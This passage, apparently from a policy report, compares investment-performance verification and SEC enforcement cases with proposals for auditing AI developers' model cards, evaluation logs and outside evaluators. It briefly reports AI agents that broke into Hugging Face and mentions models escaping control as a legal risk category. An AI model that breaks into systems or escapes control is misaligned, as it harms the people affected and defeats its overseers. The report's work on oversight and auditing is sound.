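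A firm that wants such assurance can pay for a performance examination, which tests one composite and its report. The firm can have this done only alongside or after a verification. In a verification alone, the verifier may sample accounts from only some of the firm's composites, so a verified firm can still give a client a report with a wrong number.

Both checks require records. CFA Institute requires firms to keep the data that supports every item in their reports and advertisements, for every period shown, and to be able to produce it within a reasonable time. A firm that relies on another company's records is still responsible for ensuring that those records meet the standard.

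CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Verifiers When Verifying Asset Owners* (2025) details how a verifier checks asset owners, such as pension funds that invest their own money. The verifier obtains lists of all the funds and accounts, including closed ones, and tests whether the lists are complete. It samples accounts from the whole period and checks that each is in the right composite, or group of accounts. It also looks for accounts with unusual returns, which may be in the wrong composite. It recalculates some of the returns and compares holdings with statements from custodians and brokers. Asking the staff isn't enough where the verifier could inspect a document or redo a calculation, and missing documents or errors are a reason to take a larger sample.

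Before the verifier issues its report, the organisation's management must sign a letter stating that the organisation complies with the standards, has not knowingly presented misleading performance, and has withheld no relevant documents. The verifier's report must state that the testing used samples and that the report gives no assurance on any specific performance report or on how effectively the organisation's controls operated. If the records can't support a verification, the verifier must not issue a report.

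The AIMR standards of 1993 similarly distinguished between checking a firm and checking a result. A Level I verification confirmed that every qualifying account, including those that had left, belonged to a composite. A Level II verification also checked specific composites in detail, including asset prices, trades and income. If the records were too poor, the verifier had to issue a qualified opinion explaining why.

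AI developers could use the same division of work. A verifier could examine a developer's procedures once a year, including who may start a test, who may discard one, and how a score gets from the log to the launch page. An examination of the card could also be compulsory for each major model, because a company with excellent procedures can still publish the wrong number.

### Finding a run that the developer left out

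An auditor can check whether a printed score is real by looking for the log behind it in the developer's records. To check whether the card is complete, the auditor can start from those records and look for each run in the card. An auditor who samples only from the developer's list of disclosed runs can't find an undisclosed one.

An auditor looking for tests missing from the report does better to start from a list the developer keeps for another purpose, such as the records of the software that assigns jobs to its computers. Suppose these records show 2,000 test jobs, and the developer wrongly left 20 of them out of the report. An auditor who picks 100 jobs at random and checks whether each is in the report has a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If the developer left out only five, the chance falls to 23%. Auditors can improve these odds by concentrating on the weeks before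 release and on the benchmarks that appear in the advertising.

A tamper-evident log makes it detectable if the developer deletes embarrassing jobs before the auditor arrives. The log uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, and with a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

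In a hash-chained log, each entry describes a run and contains the hash of the previous entry. Every evening the developer sends the newest hash to an outside body. Suppose the developer has logged 40 runs and later deletes entry 17. Entry 18 still contains the hash of the missing entry, so the gap is visible. The developer could rewrite entries 18 to 40 to close it, but the last hash would then differ from the one the outside body holds. Without that outside copy, the developer could rebuild the whole log undetected.

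A developer can commit to a score without revealing it. The developer adds a long random string to the score, files a hash of the two together, and later publishes both the score and the string. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the score hasn't changed. Without the string, a competitor could hash every possible score and see which one matched, since a benchmark of 500 tasks has only 501 possible scores.

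These methods prove that nobody has removed or altered an entry since the developer filed the hash, but not that the entry was true or that the developer logged every run. An unlogged run on a separate machine leaves no gap in the chain, so these methods can't detect it.

A standard could forbid developers to cite any run they hadn't logged in advance. Every good run in a card would then be in the log, but developers would lose nothing by not logging bad runs, since they don't want to cite them. In website security, by contrast, even a fraudster has to log a false certificate, because browsers such as Chrome reject any security certificate that doesn't appear in public tamper-evident logs.

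Still, compulsory logging would make unlogged runs much less useful. If the developer has to register a test before running it and then report the average of the registered runs, a lucky score in an earlier secret run won't help it. It could still use secret runs to decide which benchmarks to register, or register a test and submit a good result it already had. The outside body can make this harder by choosing the questions from a larger pool after the developer has registered.

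Computing bills are unlikely to reveal the secret runs. At the rate that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, ten runs of a 500-task coding benchmark would use about two billion tokens, which could easily go unnoticed among a large company's other work. A more reliable method is for the benchmark's owner to keep the questions and grade the answers on its own server, which then records every attempt. This works as long as the developer can't save the questions and practise on them elsewhere.

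### Is it the same model?

Hashes can also help connect a score to a product. The tester records the hash of the model's weights file, and an auditor later compares it with the hash of the file on the company's servers. This check would have exposed the difference between the two Mavericks without anyone running a test.

A matching hash doesn't cover the system prompt, the reasoning settings or the filters, so the auditor has to compare these separately. A mismatch can be a false alarm, because compressing a model to make it cheaper to run changes the hash completely even if the answers hardly change. The developer then has to show that the two versions perform equivalently on the claim in question. An auditor should also buy access as an ordinary customer and repeat some of the tests, in case customers' requests go to servers running something else.

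### What outside testers do now

Before a release, outsiders mostly test for danger. METR examined checkpoints of o3 for autonomous abilities, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol on biology, and the UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyberattacks. Most outside checks of ordinary capability scores come after the release, from groups such as Epoch AI and ARC Prize, so customers usually see the headline score before anyone independent has repeated the test.

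The early testers often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that until recently testers often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Testing that late could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

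Apollo proposes that evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and companies have begun to move in this direction. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, despite doubts about the science and the field's independence. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

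An evaluator inside the company is much better placed to notice an omitted run, since it may see the internal dashboards and hear colleagues complain about a bad score. But access alone doesn't produce a finding. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure such access yields useful results. For a card, the results would be useful if the evaluator stated which records it had examined, what it had looked for, and which of the printed claims it could support. A statement like "We had full access for six weeks" includes none of this. A standard should require the evaluator to sign a statement about specific claims, as a TPC auditor does.

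### Assurance levels and audit cards

Checks differ so much in depth that readers need to know which kind a developer has had. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information. The auditors would see such things as model internals, training processes, computing records and interviews with staff. They would report their conclusions at one of four AI Assurance Levels:

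| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at the organisation | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and a fuller range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
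| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An audit at the lower levels might discover that a developer has deliberately hidden its bad runs, but on this scale only an audit at the highest level could rule out such deception, and nobody can yet carry one out. Any standard adopted soon will therefore have to accept a card that auditors have checked but can't certify as complete.

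Other features of the proposal also suit model cards. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. They would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse automatically when those conditions were no longer met, for example after a significant update to the model. The public could read a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes regulators got the full one. But the proposal covers safety and security, so it would leave most coding and mathematics scores unchecked. Several of its co-authors also work for organisations that could expect to carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Their affiliations are a reason to want outside criticism of the scheme, though not to reject it.

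Auditors have been poor at describing their own work. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) presents a form for auditors to report who they were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the company selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 1.15 for how they tested it, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, the category that covers selection and payment. Seven of the reports came from Apollo, METR or the UK's AI Security Institute, and all seven scored zero for integrity. The grades measure only what the reports disclosed, so a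 zero for integrity means that readers couldn't tell from the report whether anyone had influenced the results.

### Who pays the checker

Investment firms choose and pay their own verifiers, which creates a conflict of interest that GIPS has to limit. CFA Institute's *Guidance Statement on Verifier Independence When Verifying Fiduciary Managers* (2025) stresses that a verifier must be unbiased and must not test its own work. If the verifier's profession has a stricter rule, the stricter rule applies. In proposed guidance, CFA Institute said a verifier must leave some tasks to the firm, such as assigning accounts to composites and calculating returns. An equivalent rule for AI would bar a company from certifying scores produced by test software it built for the developer.

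Outside evaluators have proposed similar rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would exclude evaluators that a frontier company owns or governs, or that do other significant business with one. Evaluators could not accept payment that depends on their findings, and would keep full editorial control.

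In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the Forum's twelve member organisations are closely tied to the AI industry through donors and former staff. One member's chief executive, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the Forum's more detailed independence rules, which cover current employment but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and which let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

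These are opportunities for bias, but Bak-Coleman's evidence doesn't establish that any evaluator has softened a finding. The most troubling gap concerns future access. An evaluator that receives the same fee whatever it finds may still worry that it won't be invited back after a harsh report. A ban on payment for favourable findings doesn't remove the incentive of another contract.

It would help more if developers didn't choose their own auditors. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors and fix their terms for several years. Brundage and colleagues don't settle on a payment model, but they call for urgent work on alternatives to auditors depending on the companies they audit. They also want standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies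 they audit. They propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, and they model it on the American board that oversees the accountants of public companies.

### Time, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

Starting tests earlier gives testers more time before release, but it also makes the model more likely to change afterwards, so they would have to repeat a sample of the slow tests on the final version. Checks of capability claims can wait until after release. A developer could publish a coding score marked "not yet checked" and add the auditor's result a month later, because an exaggerated score does limited harm in that time. But a claim that a model can't help someone make a weapon needs to be checked before release.

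Developers also want to protect their systems, and evaluators have to keep their held-back test questions private (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*). If an evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers, the developer could keep them and train on them. If the developer hands over the weights instead, someone may steal them from the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Private test questions need protection from the developer, such as a sealed computing environment from which neither side can copy the other's files.

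There may not be enough auditors to do these checks. METR took 15 days to check o3 and o4-mini together. If each of the 28 models in the Free Systems index took that long, one team would need 420 days to check them all for just one kind of risk. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality, and recommend an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities. They warn that without high standards, auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

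A binding standard could begin with what the existing auditors can manage. Every developer would keep its records and file its log hashes from the start, which takes little effort and can't be done retrospectively. Auditors would examine the cards of the most capable models in full and a random sample of the others. Developers wouldn't know in advance which of the less capable models the auditors would pick, so they would have to keep all their records in order.

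## How false claims of compliance are punished in the investment industry

An investment firm that falsely claims to follow GIPS, CFA Institute's standards, may be committing fraud, even though no American law requires firms to follow them. The SEC, the American markets regulator, has fined firms for such claims and barred at least one manager from the industry. An auditor who finds a breach can refuse to sign, but neither auditors nor CFA Institute can fine anyone.

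### How a voluntary claim acquires legal force

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 forbids investment advisers from deceiving clients or prospective clients. A false or misleading statement breaks the Act if it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and if the adviser was at fault. One provision requires intent or extreme recklessness, while two others require only carelessness. The SEC doesn't have to prove that any investor believed the statement or lost money.

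A claim of compliance with GIPS is easy to test because it covers every applicable requirement, so one clear breach makes it false. CFA Institute forbids firms from claiming compliance "except for" certain requirements, and from using looser phrases, such as calling a calculation method "consistent" with GIPS. If partial claims were allowed, a firm could argue afterwards about which requirements it had meant.

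Firms must notify CFA Institute when they first claim compliance, then file an updated form by 30 June each year with information as of the previous 31 December. When this notice was only a proposal, the law firm K&L Gates wrote in *SEC Administrative Law Judge Bars Investment Manager for Misrepresenting GIPS Compliance* that it expected the notice to make firms that claim compliance easier to identify and so more exposed to SEC scrutiny. Filing the form doesn't prove that the claim is true, though. CFA Institute leaves punishment to regulators and encourages them to consider action against firms that falsely claim compliance.

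### Three advertisements that hid a bad year

The most detailed account of a false claim is the SEC's *In the Matter of ZPR Investment Management, Inc., and Max E. Zavanelli* (2015). In early 2006 ZPR, a small firm in Orange City, Florida, hired a verifier, Ashland Partners, to help it comply with GIPS and to check its compliance every quarter. Ted Bauchle, ZPR's operations manager, said the firm wanted to compete for institutional clients. Max Zavanelli, its founder and owner, disputed this but testified that he wanted "bragging rights".

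A firm that claims compliance in an advertisement must follow a separate set of GIPS rules, the Advertising Guidelines. In early 2008, these required an advertisement that reported performance to show the return for the current period to date, along with either annualised returns over one, three and five years or the returns for each of five years. ZPR's advertisements from that time included the period-to-date return and more than five years of annual returns.

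Then the firm's small-company strategy began losing money, and lost more than its benchmark, the Russell 2000 index. In October, November and December, ZPR ran advertisements in *Smart Money* magazine that still claimed compliance but left out the required returns. They showed much longer periods instead:

| Advertisement | Period-to-date return, omitted | Benchmark, same period | Ten-year return, printed | Benchmark, ten years |
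|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| October 2008 | −17.0% | −9.4% | 278% | 71% |
| November 2008 | −12.7% | −2.6% | 415% | 148% |
| December 2008 | −18.4% | −10.4% | 358% | 112% |

Bauchle testified that the firm had changed the format to leave out the bad results, and that he had warned Zavanelli that the new advertisements broke the guidelines. Zavanelli said the format had changed to fit the available space, but he admitted telling colleagues to keep the footnote that claimed compliance. ZPR had shown Ashland an advertisement earlier that year, but it didn't show Ashland the new format.

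Ashland did see the firm's newsletters. In November 2008 it told ZPR that any newsletter that claimed compliance and reported returns must either follow the guidelines or come with a full GIPS report. Bauchle once sent readers the full report. Zavanelli was upset because it revealed how little money the firm managed, and he told Bauchle not to do it again. Two newsletters in 2009 then mentioned GIPS compliance without the required returns.

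Ashland resigned in July 2010 because it was no longer comfortable vouching for ZPR's claim. ZPR's entry in a database run by Morningstar, an investment research company, still said that Ashland had verified the firm "to the present". Bauchle had chosen those words so that he wouldn't have to update the entry every quarter. With an end date, the statement would have stayed true after Ashland left, and readers could have seen that the verification was getting old. The entry also said twice that the SEC wasn't investigating the firm, when it was.

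SEC examiners visited ZPR in February 2009 and wrote to the firm in January 2010 about the December 2008 advertisement. ZPR replied that it had corrected its advertising, and for a few months it generally showed the missing returns. But in early 2011 it ran three more advertisements that presented it as the top-ranked manager, claimed compliance and again omitted required results.

### The defence that every number was true

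ZPR argued that all the returns it printed were accurate, that the missing ones were on its website and in the report it sent to prospective clients, and that verifiers had confirmed its compliance. It also said that no investor had hired it in the autumn of 2008 after seeing the advertisements, and that the returns missing in 2011 would have made it look good.

The SEC answered that the claim of compliance was itself false, and that accurate returns elsewhere in the advertisement couldn't make it true. The advertisements didn't tell readers that anything was missing or where to find it, and ZPR sent prospective clients its full report only with a contract. The verifiers' reports didn't help ZPR either, because verification doesn't establish that a firm's advertisements follow the guidelines. The false claim could also cause harm by getting ZPR onto a shortlist regardless of its returns,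 since many institutions won't consider a manager that doesn't comply with GIPS.

The SEC's answer about 2011 is the most relevant to a standard against selective reporting. The guidelines prescribe which periods firms must report so that clients can compare them, and ZPR had chosen the periods in which it ranked first. It didn't matter whether the omitted returns were good or bad. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that claimed to have reported every run would be making a false claim even if the missing runs had decent results.

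ZPR later relied on *Flannery*, a case about a slide that described a fund's "typical" portfolio as 55% invested in one kind of security when the true share was about 100%. A federal appeals court had found only thin evidence that the error was material, partly because clients could have seen the correct figure six weeks earlier. The SEC's *Order Denying Motion for Reconsideration* (2016) rejected the comparison because ZPR had advertised to the general public, and people who never contacted the firm would have seen only the false claim.

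An in-house SEC judge heard the case first, in *In the Matter of ZPR Investment Management, Inc., and Max E. Zavanelli* (2014). The judge fined the firm $250,000 and Zavanelli $660,000, and barred him from working with investment advisers, brokers and several other kinds of financial firm. In 2015 the commissioners kept the bar and the firm's fine but reduced Zavanelli's to $570,000, because they couldn't establish what part he had played in the Morningstar entries. His new fine consisted of $65,000 for each 2008 advertisement and $75,000 for each 2011 advertisement and each of the two newsletters.

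These penalties were heavy for a case in which, as K&L Gates emphasised, every reported return was accurate and nobody showed that an investor had lost money. Zavanelli's history counted against him. He had repeated the offence after the firm promised to stop. In 1987 he had also settled an SEC case without admitting or denying findings that he had advertised results for three years in which no trading took place and had claimed a doctorate he never completed.

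### The disclaimer that worked

Zavanelli and the firm appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In *ZPR Investment Management Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2017), the court upheld the bar and nearly all the findings. It also gave its own reason for distinguishing *Flannery*, which was that readers who see the word "typical" have notice that they should look further, while those who see a claim of GIPS compliance are led to believe they don't need to.

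They set aside only one finding, which concerned the December 2009 newsletter. Zavanelli had written "All numbers are GIPS compliant" below a list of returns on its third page. On the next page, under a bold, underlined heading about GIPS compliance, he wrote that the report was not compliant and was never intended to be.

The SEC had called the two passages misleading because it read them together as a claim of partial compliance, which GIPS forbids. The Eleventh Circuit decided that the false sentence wouldn't have mattered to a reasonable investor who also read the disclaimer. General cautionary language wouldn't have been enough, but this disclaimer explicitly addressed the exact point on which the earlier sentence was false, and the newsletter repeated it.

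The ban on partial claims is therefore stricter than the law of fraud. A firm can break the ban and escape liability for fraud if it contradicts its claim clearly enough that nobody is misled. To stop such claims as well, a standard-setter needs its own sanction, such as withdrawing the right to use the standard's name.

The ruling cut Zavanelli's penalty by $75,000, to $495,000. The court also sent the firm's $250,000 penalty back to the SEC, because it was a single sum for all the violations and the judges couldn't tell how much of it related to the newsletter. The SEC's *Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2018) resolved that question in March 2018, about nine and a half years after the first non-compliant advertisement.

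### The smaller penalty for the bigger lie

The SEC's *Stan D. Kiefer & Associates and Stanley D. Kiefer* (2002) describes a money manager in Manhattan Beach, California, who advertised a performance record going back to 1983, although he managed no client money until about 1993. Kiefer had copied the returns from a book by another money manager. In mid-1998 his brochure gave the firm's assets as $250 million, when they were $17 million.

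Kiefer also falsely claimed that auditors had checked his returns and that the returns complied with the AIMR standards, the American predecessor of GIPS. He had a relative pretend to work for the auditors and contact a representative of the people who found clients for him. When the false advertising began in July 1997, he had fewer than 25 clients and about $2 million. By December 1999, he had more than 500 clients and about $50 million.

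Kiefer settled without admitting or denying the findings, and he and his firm paid a joint penalty of $10,000. At an annual fee of 1%, $50 million would bring in $500,000 a year, so the penalty would be about a week's income. The other terms probably cost him more. He couldn't take new clients for a year, had to pay an independent consultant to review his practices for two years, and had to send the order to his existing clients.

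The two penalties can't be compared directly because Kiefer settled, while Zavanelli fought the case and had a record. Still, ZPR and its owner originally faced a combined $820,000 in penalties for omitting accurate returns, 82 times what Kiefer paid for inventing a track record. An adviser considering a false claim in 2002 could hardly have predicted the penalty. K&L Gates also lists the case of Locke Capital Management, in which a false GIPS claim came with an invented client and falsified records. The fines and repaid gains exceeded $3.5 million.

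### The Marketing Rule applies without a claim

A firm that falsely claims to comply with GIPS can be punished under fraud law, but a firm that never mentions GIPS makes no such claim. The SEC also regulates advertising directly. Its 1961 rule prohibited false and misleading advertisements in general terms, and ZPR broke that rule too. In December 2020 the SEC replaced it with the much more detailed Marketing Rule, which advisers had to follow from November 2022. The new rule covers advisers that are registered with the SEC or should be, whether or not they follow GIPS.

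The rule requires advisers to be fair and balanced in choosing which results and time periods to show. An adviser that shows returns before fees must show returns after fees at least as prominently. For any portfolio other than a private fund, advisers must also show results for one, five and ten years, or for the portfolio's whole life if that is shorter. These periods must end no earlier than the last calendar year-end.

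These periods might not have exposed ZPR's bad year, because an advertisement in December 2008 could have used figures that ended in December 2007, before the losses. The SEC would then have had to argue that leaving out such a large recent loss wasn't fair and balanced. GIPS was better suited to catching this omission because its period-to-date return would have included the loss.

An adviser that advertises the results of accounts with similar strategies must normally include every such account. It may leave some out only if doing so doesn't make the advertised result materially higher. In the earlier example, five accounts together earned 2.65%. The rule would presumably forbid leaving out account E, which lost 11%, because that would raise the return to 5.1%, but it would allow leaving out account A, which gained 18%, because the return would fall to 0.9%.

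Advisers also need a reasonable basis for believing that they can substantiate any material fact they state if the SEC asks. If an adviser can't produce the evidence on request, the SEC presumes that the adviser had no such basis. This provision is useful to copy because only the firm has the records. An AI developer under the same duty would have to produce the logs behind a score, without the regulator first having to prove the score false.

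Hypothetical performance means results that none of the adviser's actual portfolios achieved, such as projections or the results of testing a strategy on past prices. The adviser may advertise these results only if it has policies to ensure that they are relevant to the intended audience and it explains the assumptions, risks and limitations. In practice, this keeps most hypothetical results off public websites, where anyone might read them.

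### What the SEC has penalised since 2023

The first case under the new rule came in August 2023. Titan Global Capital Management had advertised annualised returns of up to 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy, based on the assumption that its first three weeks of performance would continue all year. A gain of about 21% in three weeks produces that figure when compounded over a year. Titan paid a penalty of $850,000, which also covered other violations, and gave up about $192,000 in gains and interest.

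The SEC then announced three groups of settlements:

| Date | Firms | Main faults | Combined penalties |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| September 2023 | 9 | Hypothetical results on public websites without the required policies | $850,000 |
| April 2024 | 5 | The same, with further violations at one firm | $200,000 |
| September 2024 | 9 | Untrue or unsubstantiated claims; testimonials and ratings without proper disclosures | $1,240,000 |

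The 23 firms paid an average of about $100,000 each. Four firms in the April group paid reduced penalties because they had corrected their advertising before the SEC contacted them. Vedder Price's *SEC Settles Enforcement Proceedings Against Adviser for Alleged Marketing Rule Violation* describes another settlement over hypothetical performance, for $430,000.

Most of these faults were easy to find. An SEC lawyer can see a projected return on a public website and ask the firm for its policy. Discovering that an adviser left a poorly performing account out of an average takes far more work, because the evidence is in the adviser's own records. The settlements are therefore weak evidence of how well the SEC can detect selective reporting.

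The SEC's staff has since relaxed its reading of the rule. In guidance from March 2025, it said that advisers could show the return on a single investment before fees only, provided they show the whole portfolio's returns before and after fees at least as prominently. Advisers then don't have to work out how to divide a fee among investments, and clients can still see what the whole portfolio earned.

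### Whether the threat deters anyone

False claims of compliance have rarely led to a published case. Besides ZPR, K&L Gates names four SEC cases, dated between 1999 and 2012, as examples, so the list may not be complete. But even if the true number were three times as high, the SEC would have brought roughly one case a year, while more than a thousand firms claimed compliance.

Despite the small number of cases, it is hard to believe that nearly every firm complied in the earlier years. Financial Planning's *SEC Warns Firms to Adhere to Standards*, an article from the AIMR period, quotes one speaker who thought it "fairly prevalent" for advisers to advertise compliance without all the required disclosures. Another speaker thought that some firms claimed compliance just to keep up with their competitors.

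The SEC found ZPR's false claim through a routine examination, but these can be far apart. The SEC judge's decision mentions examinations of the firm in 1996 and 2009. Anyone with the magazine and the guidelines could have spotted the breach, yet ZPR was still running non-compliant advertisements more than two years later. A false claim that a system card includes every run would be much harder to spot.

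After its verifier resigned, ZPR hired a new one, which issued a report covering 2010 in early 2011. The SEC pointed out that American public companies must report when their auditor resigns. Firms claiming GIPS compliance had no equivalent duty, but a standard for AI reports could easily include one.

Competitors can also take false claims of compliance to court. In *Riggs v. Columbia Partners*, a 1997 case between two investment managers, a federal court in Washington held that a firm commits false advertising if it advertises compliance with the AIMR standards while knowing that it doesn't comply. The firm in that case had broken the rules by adding a previous firm's results to its own record. A rival may be better than an examiner at noticing such violations, and has a commercial reason to complain.

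The fines are probably too small and too unlikely to deter firms much. Suppose a false claim wins a client worth $100,000 a year in fees and carries a 5% risk of a $250,000 penalty. The expected cost is $12,500, which the client's fees cover in about seven weeks. A bar from the industry is probably a stronger deterrent, because it ends the career of the person who made the decision. Bad publicity may also cost a firm more than the fine, though this was not measured in any of these cases.

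The defendants whose size is known were small. ZPR had about 105 clients, $164 million and five employees in late 2013, and Kiefer's firm was even smaller. Large managers may comply more carefully because they can afford specialists and outside checks, or their breaches may be harder to find. We can't tell which from these cases, or predict from them how a regulator would fare against a defendant as large as a frontier AI company, for which a fine of $250,000 would be trivial.

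A firm can most simply avoid liability for a false compliance claim by making no claim at all. Zavanelli conceded that ZPR could have published its 2011 advertisements without mentioning GIPS, in which case the guidelines wouldn't have applied. Managers of pension money can't easily forgo claiming compliance, but many hedge fund and private equity managers can, and the risk of prosecution gives them one more reason not to adopt GIPS.

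## What could make a standard for AI reports binding

AI developers could avoid a voluntary reporting standard by never claiming to follow it, as investment firms can with the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS). Four things could make a standard binding: a statute that prescribes the report, a law against false statements, membership of a body that disciplines its members, and a contract with a buyer.

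| Source of force | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Is silence a way out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute prescribing the report | Developers above a size set by law | A regulator or attorney general | No, for anything the statute lists |
| Law against false statements | Anyone who makes a claim of the kind it covers | Regulators and attorneys general, sometimes competitors or customers | Mostly |
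| Self-regulatory body | Its members | The body itself, by fines or expulsion | Yes, unless the law makes developers join |
| Buyer's contract | Whoever sells to that buyer | The buyer | No, but the developer can give up the sale |

A developer that says nothing about a test usually doesn't break a law against false statements. But a developer that makes a true statement about the test can still break that law if the statement misleads through what it leaves out.

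### California's summaries

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those developers count as large if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (California Legislature, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Every covered developer must publish a short report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, including basics such as its release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping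 with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. A system card counts as the report if it contains all this.

Because the Act requires only summaries, a developer doesn't have to count its runs, describe its prompts and tools, or let anybody check the results. Suppose it tests a model's knowledge of weapons under ten set-ups, with a danger threshold of 60%, and the scores range from 48% to 63%. A card that reported "scores around 50%, below our threshold" would contain a summary of a result, but the developer might still break the law, because the Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, and the attorney general could enforce it here only after learning of the 63% score.

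An employee might reveal selective reporting, since a colleague can remember a run that is missing from the records. The Act protects staff who assess or manage these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. This may be the Act's most useful provision for catching selective reporting.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The penalty clause also names only large developers, so a smaller developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the Act but apparently owe no civil penalty under it.

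SB 53 as enacted doesn't require outside audits, though legislators had considered them. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they were required by SB 1047, the earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The August 2025 draft of SB 53 analysed in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) also had a section on them. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without such verification the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases. That seems likely for omitted runs, which nobody outside the company can see.

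Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. They describe an approach where the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. They consider the Act a critical first step. California's early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed their risk frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports will shape its policy for years, and the state still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. But the statute is much better developed on trust than on verification, since it gives no state office the right to test a model or demand the logs behind a score.

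### What New York and Illinois add

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The reports it requires are nearly identical to those California requires. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

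New York, by contrast, is creating an office that can write rules. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* places the office within the Department of Financial Services and has large developers fund it. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency, so it could plausibly require a list of runs or a description of elicitation without a new statute. A bill that Andrew Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026 would add an annual check by an outside verifier. Among other things, the verifier would assess whether the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with the verifier's findings.

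Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed an act on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of its provisions start on January 1, 2027, and the audits start a year later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the same summaries as California, but in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier to compare many cards. The developer must give the auditor every unredacted document and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must describe its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions,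 within 30 days of receiving it. Staufer and colleagues found most of this missing from the evaluation reports they graded.

However, an audit requirement is only as demanding as the reporting rule it checks, and this audit covers compliance with an act that requires summaries. If a developer omitted nine out of ten runs from its card, the auditor could truthfully certify that it had complied, as long as the summary wasn't misleading.

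### The European Code

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice spells out how to meet them. The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. But under the Act's *Article 55*, a developer that doesn't follow the Code must show the European Commission another adequate way of complying, so developers that refuse to sign still have to meet the duties.

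The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to file a Model Report with the Commission's AI Office, normally by the day the model goes on the market. The report must include all model evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. The developer must also explain how it ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human scores and across model versions and test settings. STREAM calls for much the same information.

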